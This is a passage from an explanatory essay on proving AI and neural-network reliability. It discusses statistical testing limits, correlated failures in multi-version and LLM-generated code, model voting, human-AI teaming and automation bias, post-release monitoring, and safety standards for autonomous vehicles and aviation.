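For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1. If θ is 90%, the odds start at 9 to 1 and reach 19 to 1 after 69 million miles. If θ is 10%, they start at 1 to 9, and the car must drive 476 million miles, more than in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Relying on the saving in miles therefore requires good evidence that θ is high.

Strigini (2025) recommends that assessors also make a weaker "backup claim". For example, they might claim a failure probability of one in ten million, then add separate evidence that the probability would be no higher than one in ten thousand even if the main claim were wrong. This limits the risk in early use.

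Very low failure rates are difficult to prove for ordinary software as well as for neural networks, as Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the software.

### When test results no longer apply

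The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent, the failure rate stays the same, and the tests resemble real use. Suppose 300 test drives consist of 30 situations, each repeated ten times with trivial changes. If the ten versions of each situation always succeed or fail together, there are only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 10%, not 1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) presents a method for assessors who are unsure whether tests are independent. The method treats the chance of a failure immediately after another failure as a separate unknown.

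Distribution shift changes the failure rate. Suppose a car is 50 times as likely to crash on a snowy mile as on a dry one, and 1% of its test miles were snowy. In a place where snow covers 40% of the miles, its crash rate would be about 14 times the rate in testing.

Attackers choose their inputs, so the failure rate on ordinary inputs says little about how often they will succeed.

Software updates can also change the failure rate. Unless someone can show that an update leaves a car's behaviour unchanged, the count of failure-free miles should, strictly speaking, restart at zero. Koopman and Wagner point out that developers probably could not afford to repeat a full road-testing campaign before every update.

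The number of different ways a system can fail matters too. Koopman and Wagner note that events too rare to appear in testing can be common together. Suppose a car has 1,000 separate faults, each causing a failure once every 100 million miles on average. After 100 million miles of testing, about 370 would not have appeared. Even if engineers had fixed all the others, the car would still fail about once every 270,000 miles. Finding and fixing faults one at a time therefore works much better for a system with a few common failure modes than for one with many rare ones. This is one of the main reasons it would matter for safety if networks do fail in more ways than people.

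### Redundancy and voting

Engineers often make a system more reliable by adding components that can do the same job. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same requirements, and the system follows the majority. If three programs each fail on 10% of inputs and their failures are independent, the majority vote fails on 2.8%.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, 27 programmers each wrote a version, which then went through a million automated tests. Many versions failed on the same inputs, far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later studies found that programmers had interpreted unclear requirements in the same way or chosen similar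 designs. People who work separately can therefore make the same errors, as neural networks do.

A later analysis by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that small changes in how teams work are unlikely to solve this problem. Butler and Finelli add that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. But *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that voting can still help without independence.

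Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then compared the failures of the rest. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, they should share F₁ × F₂ / T failures on average. For example, two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests should share 1.2 failures. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected.

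The researchers also measured how much voting helped, as a share of the improvement that independence would bring:

| | Programs that passed every test | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 88% | |
| Vote among three | 90% | 0.43 |
| Vote among five | 91% | 0.44 |

When all the programs in a vote came from the same model, the share fell below 0.3. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Programs were also more likely to fail together on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a backup would be most valuable. In the earlier example of three programs, a share of 0.43 would reduce the failure rate from 10% to about 7%, not 2.8%.

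Some combinations were much better than others, and the strongest models had more distinctive failures. The twelve models were mostly small or older ones, so the figures may not apply to the best current systems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes another experiment with AI-written programs, in which a vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Voting can therefore be worthwhile even when it prevents far fewer failures than it would if the versions failed independently.

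Wind and colleagues had four groups of three models vote on their radiology questions. On average, a vote did no better than the best model in the group. All three models chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions without reference material, and on 6.5% with simple search results. In one group of large models without reference material, the vote was wrong on 14.5% of questions, and all three models chose the same wrong option on 7%. A hospital that asked a doctor to check only the answers on which the models disagreed would therefore have missed about half of that group's errors.

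More varied designs might share fewer failures. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) proposes combining neural networks with other kinds of program, such as decision trees and systems of fixed rules. Even these could fail together if they receive the same faulty information, such as readings from one broken sensor. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) describes this problem for groups of AI agents.

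### When a person and a network work better together

A person and a network can correct each other only if they make different errors and someone can tell which is right. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1%, but a person who always accepts the network's answer will still be wrong on 10%.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to do better than either when people alone were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Results were also worse for making decisions than for creating content. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they mostly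 concern older systems.

The MASAI trial of breast screening is more recent evidence that combining radiologists with software can work well in practice. The software gave radiologists answers they could accept and also directed their attention to the riskiest cases.

People may also rely too much on a network. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. A human reviewer who follows the network's mistakes provides much less protection than one who judges independently.

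This problem can grow as the network improves. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) proposed handing control to a human driver in scenes where a network was likely to fail. But Zhao and colleagues warn that a better driving system will probably make drivers trust it more and pay less attention, which makes them less able to take over. Skills may decline too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, and reported that doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of them before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed.

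### Comparing the responses

One response is to make networks err more like people, so that examiners can use what they know about human failure. Mineault and colleagues, who favour copying selected features of the brain, acknowledge that many proposals for doing so are at an early stage. This approach also conflicts with using people to check networks, because the more closely a network's errors match a person's, the fewer of them that person will catch.

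Another response is to restrict where and how people use a system. A driverless car might operate only in one city, at low speed and in good weather. This makes distribution shift less likely and reduces the number of situations that testing has to cover. Kalra recommended starting with limited pilots in constrained environments, and raising the limit on vehicle numbers only after use has shown that the vehicles are safe. However, a car must detect when it is leaving the permitted conditions. Koopman and Wagner list this as a major source of uncertainty, and Waymo's car on the flooded road shows how it can matter.

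For systems that rely on several models, developers can measure how often all of them fail together. Chen shows that one set of marked test questions is enough to put a limit on how much combining the models can help. On the MATH-500 problems, for example, no method of choosing among the models' answers was likely to exceed 97% accuracy. This measurement has the same limits as other tests. If no joint failures occur in n questions, the true rate could still be about 3/n. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends measuring the correlation again after every model update.

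Worst-case guarantees remove the need to test a sample of attacks. For some networks, researchers can prove, or establish with very high statistical confidence, that no change to a picture within a set limit will alter the network's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) correctly classified 49% of ImageNet pictures with such a guarantee, and later methods raised the figure to 71%. But the permitted change was small. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it would shift each value by about a third of a step on a 255-step brightness scale. The guarantees also do not cover other changes, such as fog or an unfamiliar object.

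Monitoring after release can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Koopman and Wagner recommend tracking near misses as well as crashes, because near misses are usually much more common. If there are 100 near misses for every crash, engineers may find and correct a fault before it injures anyone. Monitoring is less useful when the first failure could be catastrophic or affect a whole fleet at once. Koopman and Wagner want developers to have a reasonable expectation of safety before release, based on testing and sound engineering, and then to use monitoring to reduce the remaining uncertainty. They reject releasing a car that developers suspect is unsafe and fixing it later.

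Restricted use and monitoring have a practical advantage over the other responses because they can reduce risk even if researchers never settle whether networks fail in more ways than people.

### What standards and rules require

Standards for these systems generally require a reasoned argument rather than a single pass mark. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires developers to write a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. Koopman and Wagner explain that developers must link this argument to safety performance indicators and keep measuring them after release. For example, if the argument assumes that a car rarely fails to recognise a stopped school bus, the developer should check how often it fails to do so in use.

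ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. It builds on earlier standards for equipment faults and for hazards that arise even when equipment works as designed. Developers are expected to define safety requirements for the AI, control the quality of its training and test data, justify the remaining risk and monitor the system in use.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works with them in aviation, but not more autonomous systems. Applicants must define the conditions of use, show that their data represent those conditions, and provide evidence that performance will carry over to new data. The guidance also covers how well people can understand and supervise the system.

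The EU's AI Act (2024) will require providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep records, and achieve appropriate levels of accuracy and robustness. Providers will also have to address attacks such as adversarial examples, monitor systems after release, and report serious incidents. The rules on human oversight mention the danger of relying too much on a system's output. These duties do not yet apply, and cars and aircraft fall mainly under separate EU laws.

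Neither UL 4600 nor the AI Act sets a maximum failure rate for all the systems it covers. Assessors must therefore judge how much prior evidence to accept, and two of them could reach different decisions from the same test results.
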